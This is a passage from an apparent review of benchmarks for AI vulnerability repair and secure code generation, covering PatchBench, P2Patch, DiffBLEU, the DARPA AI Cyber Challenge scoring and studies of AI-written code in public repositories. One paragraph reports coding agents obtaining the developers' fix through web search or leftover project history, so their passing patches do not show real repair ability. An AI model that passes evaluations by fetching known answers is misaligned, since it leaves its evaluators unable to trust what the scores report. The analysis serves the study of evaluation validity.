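From the oldest model to the newest, the score on the new tests rose by 17 points and the PoC score by 12.5, so the gap between them narrowed. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that newer models are getting better at suppressing symptoms but not much better at satisfying the developers' tests. A third of the patches that pass the PoC check still fail, but the trend is encouraging. The existing tests rejected very few patches from any model.

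Showing an agent the PoC can widen the gap between how many patches stop the attack and how many pass the developers' tests. On the 62 Go bugs, where the PoC is readable source code, the share that stopped the attack rose from 69% to 95%, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 42% to 48%. On the 25 C and C++ bugs, where the PoC is mostly raw data, neither share changed.

### Attacking the patched program

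The fuzzers in PatchBench generate attack variants without taking the patch into account, but a real attacker can study the patch and look for a way around it. P2Patch, a repair system from October 2026 by Iranmanesh and colleagues, includes such an attacker in the repair process. One agent writes a working exploit from a description of the flaw, and a second agent patches the program until the exploit fails. The first agent then attacks the patched program. If it finds another exploit for the same weakness, the second agent has to block that too, for up to four rounds.

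Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the system on 101 CVEs, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both agents. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacker found a new working exploit after the patch had blocked the first one. With three other models, the share was between 31% and 47%. In four of the Haiku runs, the attacker was still finding new exploits in the last round.

Some of these exploits may be close variants of earlier ones. The system ran each new exploit to confirm that it worked, and it rejected exact repeats. It also asked the attacker for a different kind of attack, but didn't check that the new exploit was one. The 41% is therefore an upper limit on how often the attacker found a different kind of exploit. This matters less to someone running the software, because a patch that fails against a minor variation still leaves the software vulnerable.

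Since the system has already adjusted the patch to block the exploits found during repair, Iranmanesh and colleagues scored it with others, which they wrote by hand and never showed to the agents. They sorted these held-out exploits by whether they still worked after the developers' official fix. They calculated the share that each patch blocked, averaged over the CVEs, and gave a score of zero if there was no acceptable patch. For comparison, the same model repaired each flaw in one pass, without seeing any exploit:

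| Held-out exploits | Number | CVEs | Blocked after one-pass repair | Blocked after P2Patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official fix stops them | 324 | 101 | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Official fix doesn't stop them | 66 | 40 | 42.1% | 62.5% |

The gain comes from a minority of cases. In the first row, P2Patch did better on 17 of the 101 CVEs and worse on 3, and the two methods tied on the other 81. Most of the gain comes from the repeated attacks, and the benefit of the first exploit alone was too small to distinguish from chance. In one case, a zip slip flaw in the Java library Hutool, the first exploit did harm by leading the agent to fix a single route. The resulting patch stopped one of the five held-out exploits in the first group, while the one-pass patch stopped four.

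P2Patch also costs more, at an average of $2.09 per flaw compared with $0.45 for one pass.

Other repair systems look much weaker under these exploits than under their own checks. By its own checks, LoopRepair, which relies on a single crashing input, patched 30 of the 40 flaws that appear in both its evaluation and this test set. Iranmanesh and colleagues could score 39 of those flaws, and LoopRepair stopped every exploit in the first group for only 10 of them.

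### When the official fix is the one that fails

Gaps in official fixes can last for years. Iranmanesh and colleagues compared the second group of exploits with the later history of each project and could determine what had happened to 23 gaps that official fixes had left. Developers had closed 14 of them, after a median of just over two years, and of these the gap in plexus-utils lasted longest. The other nine were still open in August 2026, and the team has reported them to the projects. An open gap isn't always exploitable, because an outsider may have no way to reach the code.

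For plexus-utils, even the one-pass patch blocked the exploit that the 2016 fix had missed. That result is less impressive because safe ways to unpack archives are well documented, and the model may have learned one in training. For the table row with the 42.1% figure, the researchers included only exploits that the official fixes had failed to stop. Those fixes therefore score zero by definition, so the 42.1% does not show that models write better fixes than developers.

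A benchmark that uses the official fix as its reference can therefore reward the wrong patch. Suppose a benchmark used the 2016 fix for plexus-utils and treated every file that the fix accepted as ordinary input, including `../target_EVIL/f`. It would pass a patch that repeated the developers' mistake and fail one that correctly rejected the file. Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by writing their reference patches by hand, but a mistake in one would have the same effect.

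### Patches that look like the developers' fix

Shen and colleagues measured how closely the agents' patches on *SEC-bench* resemble the developers' to look for signs that models reproduce public fixes from their training data.

A recalled fix may not match the original word for word. In the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same size check as the developers, in the same place, but with a different error message, an extra comment and a change to a loop. Shen and colleagues designed a measure called DiffBLEU that ignores comments and the content of messages, and treats an added line and a removed line as different things:

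```
DiffBLEU = 0.3 × overlap between the edits, token by token
         + 0.3 × the same overlap, with keywords counting for more
         + 0.2 × match in the structure of the surrounding code
         + 0.2 × match in how data moves through that code
```

They treat a score above 0.75 as a sign of memorisation. They chose this threshold using 100 patches that three security researchers had labelled as similar or not similar to the developers' fix, and checked it on another 100. In the second set, every patch above the threshold was similar, and only 1.1% of those below it were.

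| Share of *SEC-bench* patches above 0.75 | Model alone | Model as an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

On average, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resemble the developers' fix. The validation shows that DiffBLEU detects resemblance, but resemblance doesn't prove that an agent memorized the fix. Many memory errors have an obvious repair, such as adding the missing size check in OpenEXR, and two programmers working independently might write it in nearly the same way.

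The difference between the columns is also hard to explain by memorization alone, because the same model has memorized the same data in both. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent sees more of the surrounding code, which may help the model recall the fix. A simpler explanation is that an agent can run the program and fix its mistakes, so more of its patches are correct, and correct patches tend to look alike.

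On PatchBench, where the developers' patch no longer fits the code, the share of patches scoring above 0.75 fell to between 0% and 1.4%. We would expect this drop if the agents had been recalling fixes, but the tasks also differ. About 40% of the patches on PatchBench changed none of the places that the reference patch changed, and such patches score zero whether or not the model remembers anything. A better test would be to move and rewrite the *SEC-bench* tasks themselves and run the same agents on both versions.

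Agents can also copy a fix without remembering it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes a run on the Go package `xz` in which Claude Code, with web search on, downloaded the developers' fix in its first four steps. In another run, the benchmark had left the project's full history in the working folder. The agent looked up an earlier, related issue mentioned in the bug report and found a commit with the same change the new fix needed. A human developer might well have done the same. Both patches passed every test, but neither shows whether the agent could have worked out the repair by itself.

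### Valid fixes that fail the comparison

PatchBench's strictest requirement is that outputs match those of the reference patch on ordinary inputs, which could lead it to reject valid fixes. Without this requirement, the agents' average solve rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher.

Shen and colleagues checked this by reading all 18 Codex patches that failed only on this requirement. They judged that none had fixed the vulnerability, so every rejection was justified. But the sample is small. If 15% of such rejections were mistaken, a sample of 18 would still contain no mistakes about one time in twenty. The check also covers only one agent, and the people who designed the requirement made the judgements.

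The evidence from ordinary bugs is much less clear. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, review 33 studies and audits of how researchers test patches. One of these, PatchDiff, examined 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of general software issues. Running all of the developers' available tests exposed 68 wrong patches. The PatchDiff researchers then generated inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix might behave differently, and found suspicious differences in 260 of the patches. They inspected 77 of the suspicious patches by hand:

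| Verdict | Patches |
| --- | --- |
| Incorrect | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

Between 29% and 95% of the 77 patches are incorrect, depending on how many of the 51 uncertain ones are. A benchmark that automatically failed all 77 would have been clearly correct on 22 of them.

Fixes for memory errors may be easier to judge. A fix for an overflow usually shouldn't change what the program does with valid input, so a different output is good evidence of a mistake. General bug reports often call for new behaviour without describing it fully, and the developers' version may be only one of several reasonable answers. Many security flaws also have more than one reasonable fix. If a web application is missing a permission check, for example, several different rules about who may see a page could all be secure.

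Tests can also depend on details of the developers' reference patch. Wu and colleagues cite SWE-ABS, a project that used reference patches to write stronger tests for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its researchers inspected the new tests and found that those for 53 tasks required behaviour specific to the reference patch, so they revised or removed them.

Some correct patches are rejected because of scoring errors. In the Go web framework Fiber, an agent fixed the flaw correctly and, as its instructions required, updated a test file. The developers' fix had changed the same file, so the scoring script couldn't add the developers' test and recorded a failure. According to *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, conflicts like this can affect up to about 32% of cases in a full run. The paper's own scoring script now restores the original test files before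 adding the developers' tests.

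## Combining writing, finding and fixing in one assessment

When a model writes code, reviews it and repairs what the review finds, the team using it needs to know how much vulnerable code is left. No single score for writing, finding or fixing measures this. Researchers can report the three scores side by side, take a weighted average, or follow one body of code through all three steps.

Reporting the scores side by side loses the least information, but readers have to work out how the steps combine. A recall of 70% and a patching success rate of 59% both look respectable, but a system with those scores fixes only 41% of the flaws.

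An average gives a ranking, but it lets strength in one step make up for weakness in another. Real projects don't work that way, because a brilliant patching tool is no use on a flaw that nobody has found. These three imaginary systems have the same average and each write 1,000 changes to a program:

| System | Secure when written | Recall | Patching success | Average | Flaws left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
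| A | 60% | 70% | 59% | 63% | 235 |
| B | 60% | 95% | 34% | 63% | 271 |
| C | 72% | 70% | 47% | 63% | 188 |

Changing the weights could put these three in the right order, but no fixed set of weights works in general, because the benefit of better recall depends on how well a system patches and is almost zero for one that patches badly.

Following the code through writing, flaw finding and fixing gives the team the final count it wants. However, that count doesn't show which step failed, and it applies only to code with a share of flaws similar to that of the tested code.

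### From 400 flaws to 235

For system A, the calculation is:

| Step | Calculation | Changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable when written | 1,000 × 40% | 400 |
| Flagged in review | 400 × 70% | 280 |
| Repaired | 280 × 59% | 165 |
| Left | 400 − 165 | 235 |

If v is the share of changes that are vulnerable, r is recall and s is the patching success rate, then the share still vulnerable after patching is v × (1 − r × s).

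The 59% is the best score that Shen and colleagues report on PatchBench. The same agent stops the known PoC in 97% of tasks. A team that used this figure would expect 272 repairs and only 128 flaws left, but it would be wrong about 107 of the repairs. Those 107 flaws may be more dangerous than the 120 that the review missed, because someone has marked them as fixed and nobody is likely to look again.

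Some of the 107 are not exploitable, because PatchBench also rejects patches that change the program's normal behavior. The agent stopped every attack variant in 82% of tasks. At that rate, about 170 of the original 400 changes would still be exploitable, and the other 65 of the 235 would be safe from those attacks but broken.

The review also has a false positive rate of 10%, so it flags 60 of the 600 clean changes and the system edits them needlessly. If those edits do no harm, 765 of the 1,000 changes end up secure and working, compared with 600 before the review. If one in ten of the needless edits breaks something, the total is 759.

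The formula also shows which improvement would help most. Raising recall by ten percentage points would leave 211 flaws, and raising patching success by the same amount would leave 207. Raising the secure code rate by ten points would leave only 176, because the model would write fewer flaws that need to be found and fixed.

### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying r by s assumes that the flaws a review finds are as easy to fix as the ones it misses. Suppose instead that half of the 400 flaws are easy both to find and to fix, and the other half are hard on both counts:

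| Flaws | Recall | Patching success | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 easy | 90% | 80% | 144 |
| 200 hard | 50% | 38% | 38 |
| All 400 | 70% | 59% | 182 |

The average rates are the same as before, but 218 flaws are left instead of 235. The simple calculation overestimates the number left because the flaws the review finds are mostly easy to fix. If the flaws that were easy to find were hard to fix, the system would repair only 148 and leave 252. In general, the share repaired is r × s plus the covariance between the two rates across flaws.

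The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) offers some evidence that flaws that are hard to find also tend to be hard to fix. In this contest, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, automated systems searched real open-source programs for planted flaws and patched them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, later gave two coding agents a working attack input for each of the final's 63 flaws. Neither the agents nor any contest system could patch seven of the Java flaws. Four of the seven belong to a group in the PDF library PDFBox that the paper also lists among the flaws no contest system could find. Together, the contest systems missed only 9 of the 63.

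Three of those four make the program hang. A hang leaves little evidence of where it occurred, so it is hard for a detector to distinguish one such flaw from another and for a repair tool to identify what to change.

The writing step may not be independent of the review either. A model that doesn't know a piece of code is dangerous may write it and then approve it. If recall fell from 70% to 50% on the model's own code, 282 flaws would be left. Repeating the review might not help much. Two independent reviews with 70% recall would together miss 36 of the 400 flaws, but two that miss the same flaws would still miss 120.

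### Models repairing their own code

In *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) followed code from writing through flaw detection to repair. ChatGPT wrote a course-management web application in PHP, JavaScript and Python. Cheng kept only versions that ran and passed their functional tests, and wrote exploits for their flaws. GPT-5 then looked for flaws and patched them, and the patched code was tested against both the functional tests and the exploits. Each case went through up to four rounds of this process.

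| What the model had to repair | Cases | Secure and working after one round | After up to four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole application, flaws not named | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Part of the application, flaws not named | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| One flaw, with the exploit and the relevant files | 20 | 17 | 20 |

In the second row, 12 of the 15 cases resisted every exploit after the first round, but three of those 12 had lost functions that worked before the repair. Exploit tests alone would therefore have given a success rate of 80% instead of 60%. A fourth case lost functions and was still exploitable, so the breakage rate was 4 in 15. Further rounds restored two of the four, but two parts of the PHP application never fully worked again.

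One of the two successes with whole applications is doubtful because the exploit tests for the Python version ended in errors, which were counted as failed attacks.

Cheng concludes that repair becomes more reliable as its scope narrows. The first two rows support this, although three applications is a very small sample. The third row is weaker evidence, because the model also received the flaw and a working exploit, which may have helped more than the narrower scope.

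The results give no sign that a model is worse at fixing its own code. Another model, GLM-5, repaired the same ChatGPT-written files about as well as GPT-5 did. But both models were told what the flaw was, so this doesn't test whether a model overlooks its own mistakes in review. To test that, two models would each have to review their own code and the other's.

Cheng's exploits cover only the flaws already on the list, so they can't detect new ones that the patches introduce. The closest figure comes from Dai and colleagues' comparison of hardening methods, where 4% to 7% of samples went from secure to insecure. Zhang and colleagues describe two examples from the agents they tested. One patch stopped a crash but made part of the program's encoding code unreachable, and another caused a leak by removing a call that frees memory.

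A model can also make repairs before it delivers any code. *SecReason* (2026) presents a system that monitors a model's reasoning for vulnerable drafts and prompts the model to fix them. The share of code that was both secure and working rose from below 15% to between 73% and 98%, depending on the setting. These figures cover only tasks where the unaided model tends to write vulnerable code, so the gain over all tasks would be smaller. The warnings come from rules calibrated on a body of code, and the results may be worse on code that the rules fit less well. *SecReason* also reports that false alarms broke less code when the model made repairs during its reasoning than when it repaired finished code.

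### What the AI Cyber Challenge counted

The contest shows how much a patching rate depends on its denominator. In DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA (2024) gives the semifinal's totals, and Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, gives its own:

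| | Planted | Found | Patched | Patched, of those found | Patched, of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semifinal, all teams | 59 | 22 | 15 | 68% | 25% |
| Final, all teams | 63 | 54 | 43 | 80% | 68% |
| Final, Trail of Bits alone | 63 | 28 | 19 | 68% | 30% |

Teams patched 68% of all the planted flaws, up from 25% in the semifinal. DARPA mistakenly describes these figures as shares "of the vulnerabilities identified". Teams patched 80% of the flaws they had found, up from 68% in the semifinal, so most of the improvement came from finding more flaws.

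The total number of flaws also changed after the event. A slide in an AIxCC presentation reports that, of 70 flaws, teams found 77% and patched 61%. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised both percentages although the numbers of flaws found and patched stayed the same.

The combined totals count a flaw if any of the seven systems dealt with it, much as pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A project that ran only Trail of Bits' system would have had patches for 30% of the planted flaws, less than half the combined rate.

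### How the contest turned the steps into points

The AIxCC (2025) scoring guide gives points for four kinds of submission.

| Submission | Immediately | At the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PoC that causes a repeatable crash | 2 | 1 |
| Patch that works | 6 | 3 |
| Correct verdict on a static analyser's alert | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct link between a PoC and its patch | 4 | 2 |

A patch had to pass the functional tests and stop every PoC for that flaw, including those from rival teams and the organisers. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers also checked the patches by hand after the contest.

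Zhang and colleagues ran two coding agents, both using models from 2025, on the planted flaws. On manual review, 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic test were wrong, as were 26 of 57 from the other agent.

An incorrect link cost as many points as a correct one would have earned. The organisers then multiplied the points for each challenge by an accuracy factor:

```
factor = 1 - (1 - a)^4
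```

Here a is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. Some errors didn't count, such as duplicate PoCs and patches that built but failed the functional tests. The guide's reason for not counting these patches is that developers normally revise a patch after it fails their tests.

The factor took away few points until accuracy got very low. A team that was wrong half the time lost 6% of its points, and one that was wrong four times out of five lost 41%. This made some guessing worthwhile. Suppose a team had four accurate submissions worth 20 points and considered adding a patch with a one-in-ten chance of working. Submitted early, the patch would earn 0.6 points on average, while a failure would lower the team's score by about 0.03 points. The maintainers of a real project, who have to read every bad patch, would probably penalize failures more heavily.

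Even so, the penalty decided second place. Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before the penalty, but it lost 16.3 points, largely because of bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges, and finished 8.7 points behind. Second prize was $3 million and third was $1.5 million.

The points for four of the seven teams show what the totals leave out:

| Team | PoCs | Patches | Alert verdicts | Links | Total |
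| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta (1st) | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits (2nd) | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori (3rd) | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (6th) | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |

The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for finding flaws and the highest for judging alerts, but came sixth overall because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Its total therefore doesn't reflect how good it was at finding flaws, and its patch score is a poor measure of how well it could patch.

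Reliability mattered more than the scoring rules would suggest. Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped making progress partway through, probably after the network analyser Wireshark filled their disks with about a terabyte of compiled files. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using fairly basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had kept running. The importance of reliability is useful to know for anyone who wants to run such a system, but it makes the contest a poor test of the underlying models.

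The formula also changed between rounds. *Direction for Detection* (2024) describes a semifinal formula with an extra multiplier for covering many types of weakness. The final's formula doesn't have one, so the totals from the two years aren't comparable.

### One set of flaws, three tasks

The contest tested finding and fixing but not writing. *SeCodePLT* (2024), a benchmark with results for models from early 2025, tests all three using the same set of items. Each item includes a task description, a vulnerable and a fixed version of the code, and tests for function and security. In the writing task, the model produces the code from the description or fills in a missing part. In the finding task, the model gets one version and must decide whether the code is vulnerable and name the CWE. In the fixing task, the model patches the vulnerable version, and the tests check the result.

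This makes it possible to check whether a model that is good at one task is good at the others. The table leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder, which came last in every finding and fixing test without hints and has no published figure for writing C and C++.

| Model | Writing, C/C++ | Finding, C/C++ (F1) | Fixing, C/C++ | Finding, Python (F1) | Fixing, Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9% | 0.21 | 16.2% | 0.50 | 63.9% |
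| o4-mini | 11.8% | 0.20 | 11.8% | 0.65 | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 0.36 | 14.9% | 0.38 | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.2% | 0.19 | 7.9% | 0.57 | 51.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 3.7% | 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.52 | 52.0% |

In C and C++, the rankings agree fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.7 and 0.8 for each pair of tasks. In Python, the correlation between finding and fixing is −0.2, and in Java it is −0.3. Claude ranks first at fixing in all three language groups but fourth of five at finding flaws in Python. Five models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the results give little support for using one task as a stand-in for another.

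The rankings also depend on the set-up. When the prompt listed four possible CWEs, one of them correct, Claude's F1 in C and C++ rose from 0.21 to 0.49, and Claude overtook GPT-4o. With the same hint, o4-mini fell from third to last of the five models.

*SeCodePLT*'s conclusion that fixing is harder than finding doesn't follow from its scores, because it measures finding by F1 and fixing by success rate, and the same value means different things on the two scales. Averaging the two scores has the same problem. In Python, o4-mini has a higher weighted average than Claude unless fixing gets more than 80% of the weight.

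The scores can't be used in the step-by-step calculation either, because it requires recall and the false positive rate, which can't be worked out from F1 alone. Every model also reviews and repairs the benchmark's vulnerable code instead of code it wrote itself, so the results don't show how a model's mistakes in one step affect the next.

### Should there be a single number?

A single total score is sometimes necessary, because a contest must decide who gets the prize and a company choosing between two products must pick one. Fixing the formula for the total in advance also makes it harder for a developer to advertise only its best score. A total can also reward behaviour that no separate score covers, as the contest did with speed and with linking each patch to its PoC.

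Any total score includes a judgement about what matters, and readers may not share it. The contest valued a working patch three times as highly as a PoC because a patch saves maintainers more work. That is reasonable for an overstretched open-source project, but a company with its own engineers might care far more about finding the flaws.

Severity is an obvious thing to add. The contest gave every planted flaw the same value, so five similar overflows in one function of the networking tool shadowsocks counted as five separate flaws. Weighting would fix part of this, but the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose two systems leave these flaws in the same code:

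| | Low severity | Critical | Plain count | Weights 2 and 9 | Weights 1 and 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System D | 200 | 10 | 210 | 490 | 1,200 |
| System E | 120 | 20 | 140 | 420 | 2,120 |

System E looks better by the plain count. It also looks better with weights of 2 for low flaws and 9 for critical ones, which are typical ratings on the usual ten-point scale. System D looks better if a critical flaw counts for more than eight low ones. Many security teams would probably weight critical flaws that heavily, since a single one can give an attacker full control. The scale ranks flaws by severity, but a 9 isn't 4.5 times as harmful as a 2.

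The severity ratings are also disputed. In Garrity's comparison, Claude rated flaws as far more severe than the maintainers did. If the model being tested also rates severity, it can raise its score by exaggerating.

If a benchmark must publish one number, the share of changes that are secure and working after all the steps is easier to defend than a weighted average, because it describes an outcome and doesn't require weighting the tasks. For system A, this share would be at most 76.5%. The benchmark should also publish the underlying counts, including needless edits and the flaws left at each severity level, so that readers who care mostly about critical flaws can ignore the rest.

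## What the scores say about software in use

The danger to a program's users depends on how many flaws remain in it, whether an attacker can reach them, what the attacker would gain from using them, and whether another defence would stop the attack. Even an exact count of the flaws would cover only the first of these.

### Which flaws an attacker can use

Scanners flag some code that no attacker could exploit. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk of command injection with a change by GitHub Copilot that passes a command to the operating system's shell. Outsiders who control any part of such a command can add commands of their own. But the command in this example is fixed text that stops one named service, so no outsider could have altered it.

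Reachable flaws also differ in what an attacker needs to exploit them. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of vulnerabilities in AI-written code, counts each flaw it lists equally in its total. One, in an application called MyTube, let people who hadn't logged in make themselves administrators. Another, in the encryption library wolfSSL, requires physical access to the chip, because the attacker has to disturb it while it computes.

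Other defences can limit the damage. An SQL injection flaw does less harm if the program's database account can read only one table. Such limits were inadequate in the websites covered by CVE-2025-48757, which were built with Lovable, a service that generates applications from plain descriptions. Attackers could access users' data without logging in because the databases lacked adequate rules about which rows each visitor could read.

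Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) checked exploitability on a larger scale in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. People build "vibe-coded" applications by describing what they want and leaving nearly all the code to an agent. Of 9,041 open-source examples made with Claude Code or Lovable, only 11% had a working public address, so attackers may never encounter the flaws in the rest.

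Deng and colleagues picked 200 of the public web applications at random and had AI agents audit each one four times, which produced 2,125 distinct candidate flaws. Another agent then checked whether outside input could reach each one and tried a harmless probe on the live site. Two security experts examined what remained and accepted 1,186, or 56% of the original candidates. The other 44% included mistaken reports, so real flaws that an attacker couldn't reach made up less than 44% of the candidates.

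### Fewer flaws per change, more flaws in total

Suppose a team switches to a better model and triples its output, while the share of its changes that are vulnerable falls from 40% to 25%. Reviewers still have time for only 800 changes a month. They catch 70% of the flaws in the changes they read, and the team fixes those. An attacker can reach one in five of the remaining flaws without being blocked by another defence.

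| Per month | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes written | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Vulnerable share | 40% | 25% |
| Vulnerable changes | 400 | 750 |
| Caught in review | 224 | 140 |
| Flaws left | 176 | 610 |
| Exploitable flaws left | 35 | 122 |

The model is clearly safer per change, but the team ships about three and a half times as many exploitable flaws. A code-writing benchmark measures only the second row.

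Even if reviewers could keep up, the total would rise once output exceeded 1.6 times its original level (40 divided by 25). Less growth would cancel a smaller improvement. Taken at face value, Veracode's averages for July and October 2026 imply that the insecure share fell from 44% to 38%, and a 16% rise in output would undo that.

AI output is growing much faster than 16%. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of coding agents. In projects with at least one commit attributed to AI, such commits rose from 1.6% of activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding ordinary bots. Some of these commits probably replaced code that people would have written anyway, so total output grew by less.

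Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern across applications of different sizes. Those with up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 flaws per 1,000 lines, and those with more than 20,000 had 0.22. But the average number of flaws per application rose from 2.1 to 12.4. The auditors may have missed more flaws in the larger applications, in which case the real increase is steeper.

### One flaw can be enough

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that security depends on the worst case, which for them means the worst prompt. In their view, a code generator that writes safe code for cooperative users but not for hostile ones isn't secure, and its average score is falsely reassuring.

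The argument also applies to finished programs, because an attacker chooses where to attack. Small risks add up, as they do in BaxBench's backends. A model that gets 99% of security decisions right has an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in a program that requires 200 such decisions.

An average over tasks also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A model that fails a random tenth of its tasks scores 90%, and so does one that handles nine types of weakness perfectly but always fails on a tenth type. The second model puts the same flaw into every program that needs that kind of code, so attackers who know this can reuse a single exploit. Nearly all the models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested come close to always failing on log injection.

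A strict worst-case standard gives a buyer little help in choosing between models, because almost every program fails it. Of the 200 applications that Deng and colleagues audited, 182 (91%) had at least one exploitable flaw.

Attackers don't find every flaw either, so the number of flaws matters. Suppose an application has six flaws, and attackers have a 10% chance of finding each one within a year. The chance that they find at least one is 47%, and halving the number of flaws lowers it to 27%. But if the chance of finding each flaw rises to 60%, halving the number only lowers the risk from 99.6% to 94%. The worst-case argument therefore gets stronger as language models make flaws easier to find.

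Averages are still useful for planning. A team that expects 40 vulnerable changes in every 100 needs more reviewers than one that expects 10, and rates for individual weaknesses show reviewers what to look for. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun their security checks after every change of model, because a weakness can return even when the average improves. None of this shows that any particular program is safe.

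### AI-written code in public repositories

Researchers who study real code first have to work out which parts an AI wrote. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments such as "by ChatGPT". They ran CodeQL on 7,117 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and 12.1% had at least one weakness with a CWE number.

The 12.1% is much lower than the rates on most benchmarks, but benchmarks use tasks where mistakes are likely, whereas many ordinary files contain nothing worth attacking. CodeQL also misses many flaws. On the other hand, Schreiber and Tippe counted everything below the comment as AI-written, and the first flaw was typically 43 lines further down, where a person may have written the code. The study has no human-written files for comparison.

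Liu and colleagues identified AI-written commits by signatures in the project history, such as a line naming an AI tool as co-author. They ran static analysers on the code before and after each of 302,600 such commits to find the issues each one added. Of the 484,366 issues they found, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain, so at most 10.7% were security issues. Of the issues they tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. That figure covers all types of issue, and the figure for security flaws alone may be higher or lower.

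In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a classifier that estimates from the code whether an AI wrote it. They applied it to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs and attributed less than a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI. But the classifier's published error rates imply that it labels about 29% of human-written files as AI-written, so it could have produced this result even if people had written all the vulnerable code.

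Khosravani and Mockus looked at projects that use Claude Code and found the last commit to a file before each human bug fix in it. In a result more favourable to AI, that commit was AI-written only a third as often as AI's share of commits would predict. The measure covers all bugs, not just security flaws, and excludes fixes made by Claude Code. Since 55% of Claude Code's commits describe a bug fix, it may be repairing many of its own mistakes, which this measure would miss.

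### CVEs traced to AI tools

Vibe Security Radar traces a published vulnerability to its source, starting from the commit that fixed it. Git's "blame" command shows which earlier commit added the faulty lines, and the tracker checks that commit for the signature of an AI tool. A language model then judges whether the commit introduced the flaw.

By 24 March 2026, the tracker had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high in severity. It had scanned 46,831 advisories published since May 2025, but only 24% of those had a fix to trace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 for January, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. The rise could come from more AI-written code, more people looking for flaws in it, or more tools that label their output as AI-written.

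Dividing 78 by 46,831 would be a mistake. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, described an earlier total of 74 as a lower bound, not a ratio, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 security advisories. Its code appears to be largely AI-written, but most traces of that are gone, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

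A search for commits by coding agents can miss most of them, depending on which traces it uses. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but searching for its bot account alone finds only 3.3% of them. They found only 843 commits with the signature of OpenAI's Codex, although a separate census had counted 814,522 pull requests (proposed changes) from it. The count is so low because merging a pull request often erases the signature.

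Code written by a person can also be wrongly attributed to a tool. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that authors fill in Git's records themselves and that a tool's name can match a person's. Claude and Devin, for example, are also first names. According to *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), tools that run `git blame` on the lines a fix changes are also unreliable at finding the commit that introduced the vulnerability.

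Some CVEs describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them, which had still reached the US government's database. A tracker that requires a fix should exclude most fake CVEs, but a simple count would include them.

### Developers with and without an assistant

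Controlled studies, unlike repository studies, can compare people who have an assistant with people who don't. Schreiber and Tippe summarise two early ones. Perry and colleagues found that participants with OpenAI's Codex, then a code-completion model, introduced more vulnerabilities than the control group and were more confident in their answers. Sandoval and colleagues found no such harm. They concluded that assistance raised the rate of critical security bugs by no more than 10% on low-level C tasks, which is more cautious than Schreiber and Tippe's description of the assisted participants as more secure.

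The tasks differed, so both results could be right. Confidence matters because people who trust the code are less likely to check it. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a review which found that novices in particular overestimate AI output and spend less time verifying it. If so, the share of flaws that code review catches may fall as the amount of code rises.

Both experiments used models from 2022 that completed code while a person was writing it, so the results provide little evidence about people who hand a whole application to an agent.

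### Flaws that benchmarks rarely test

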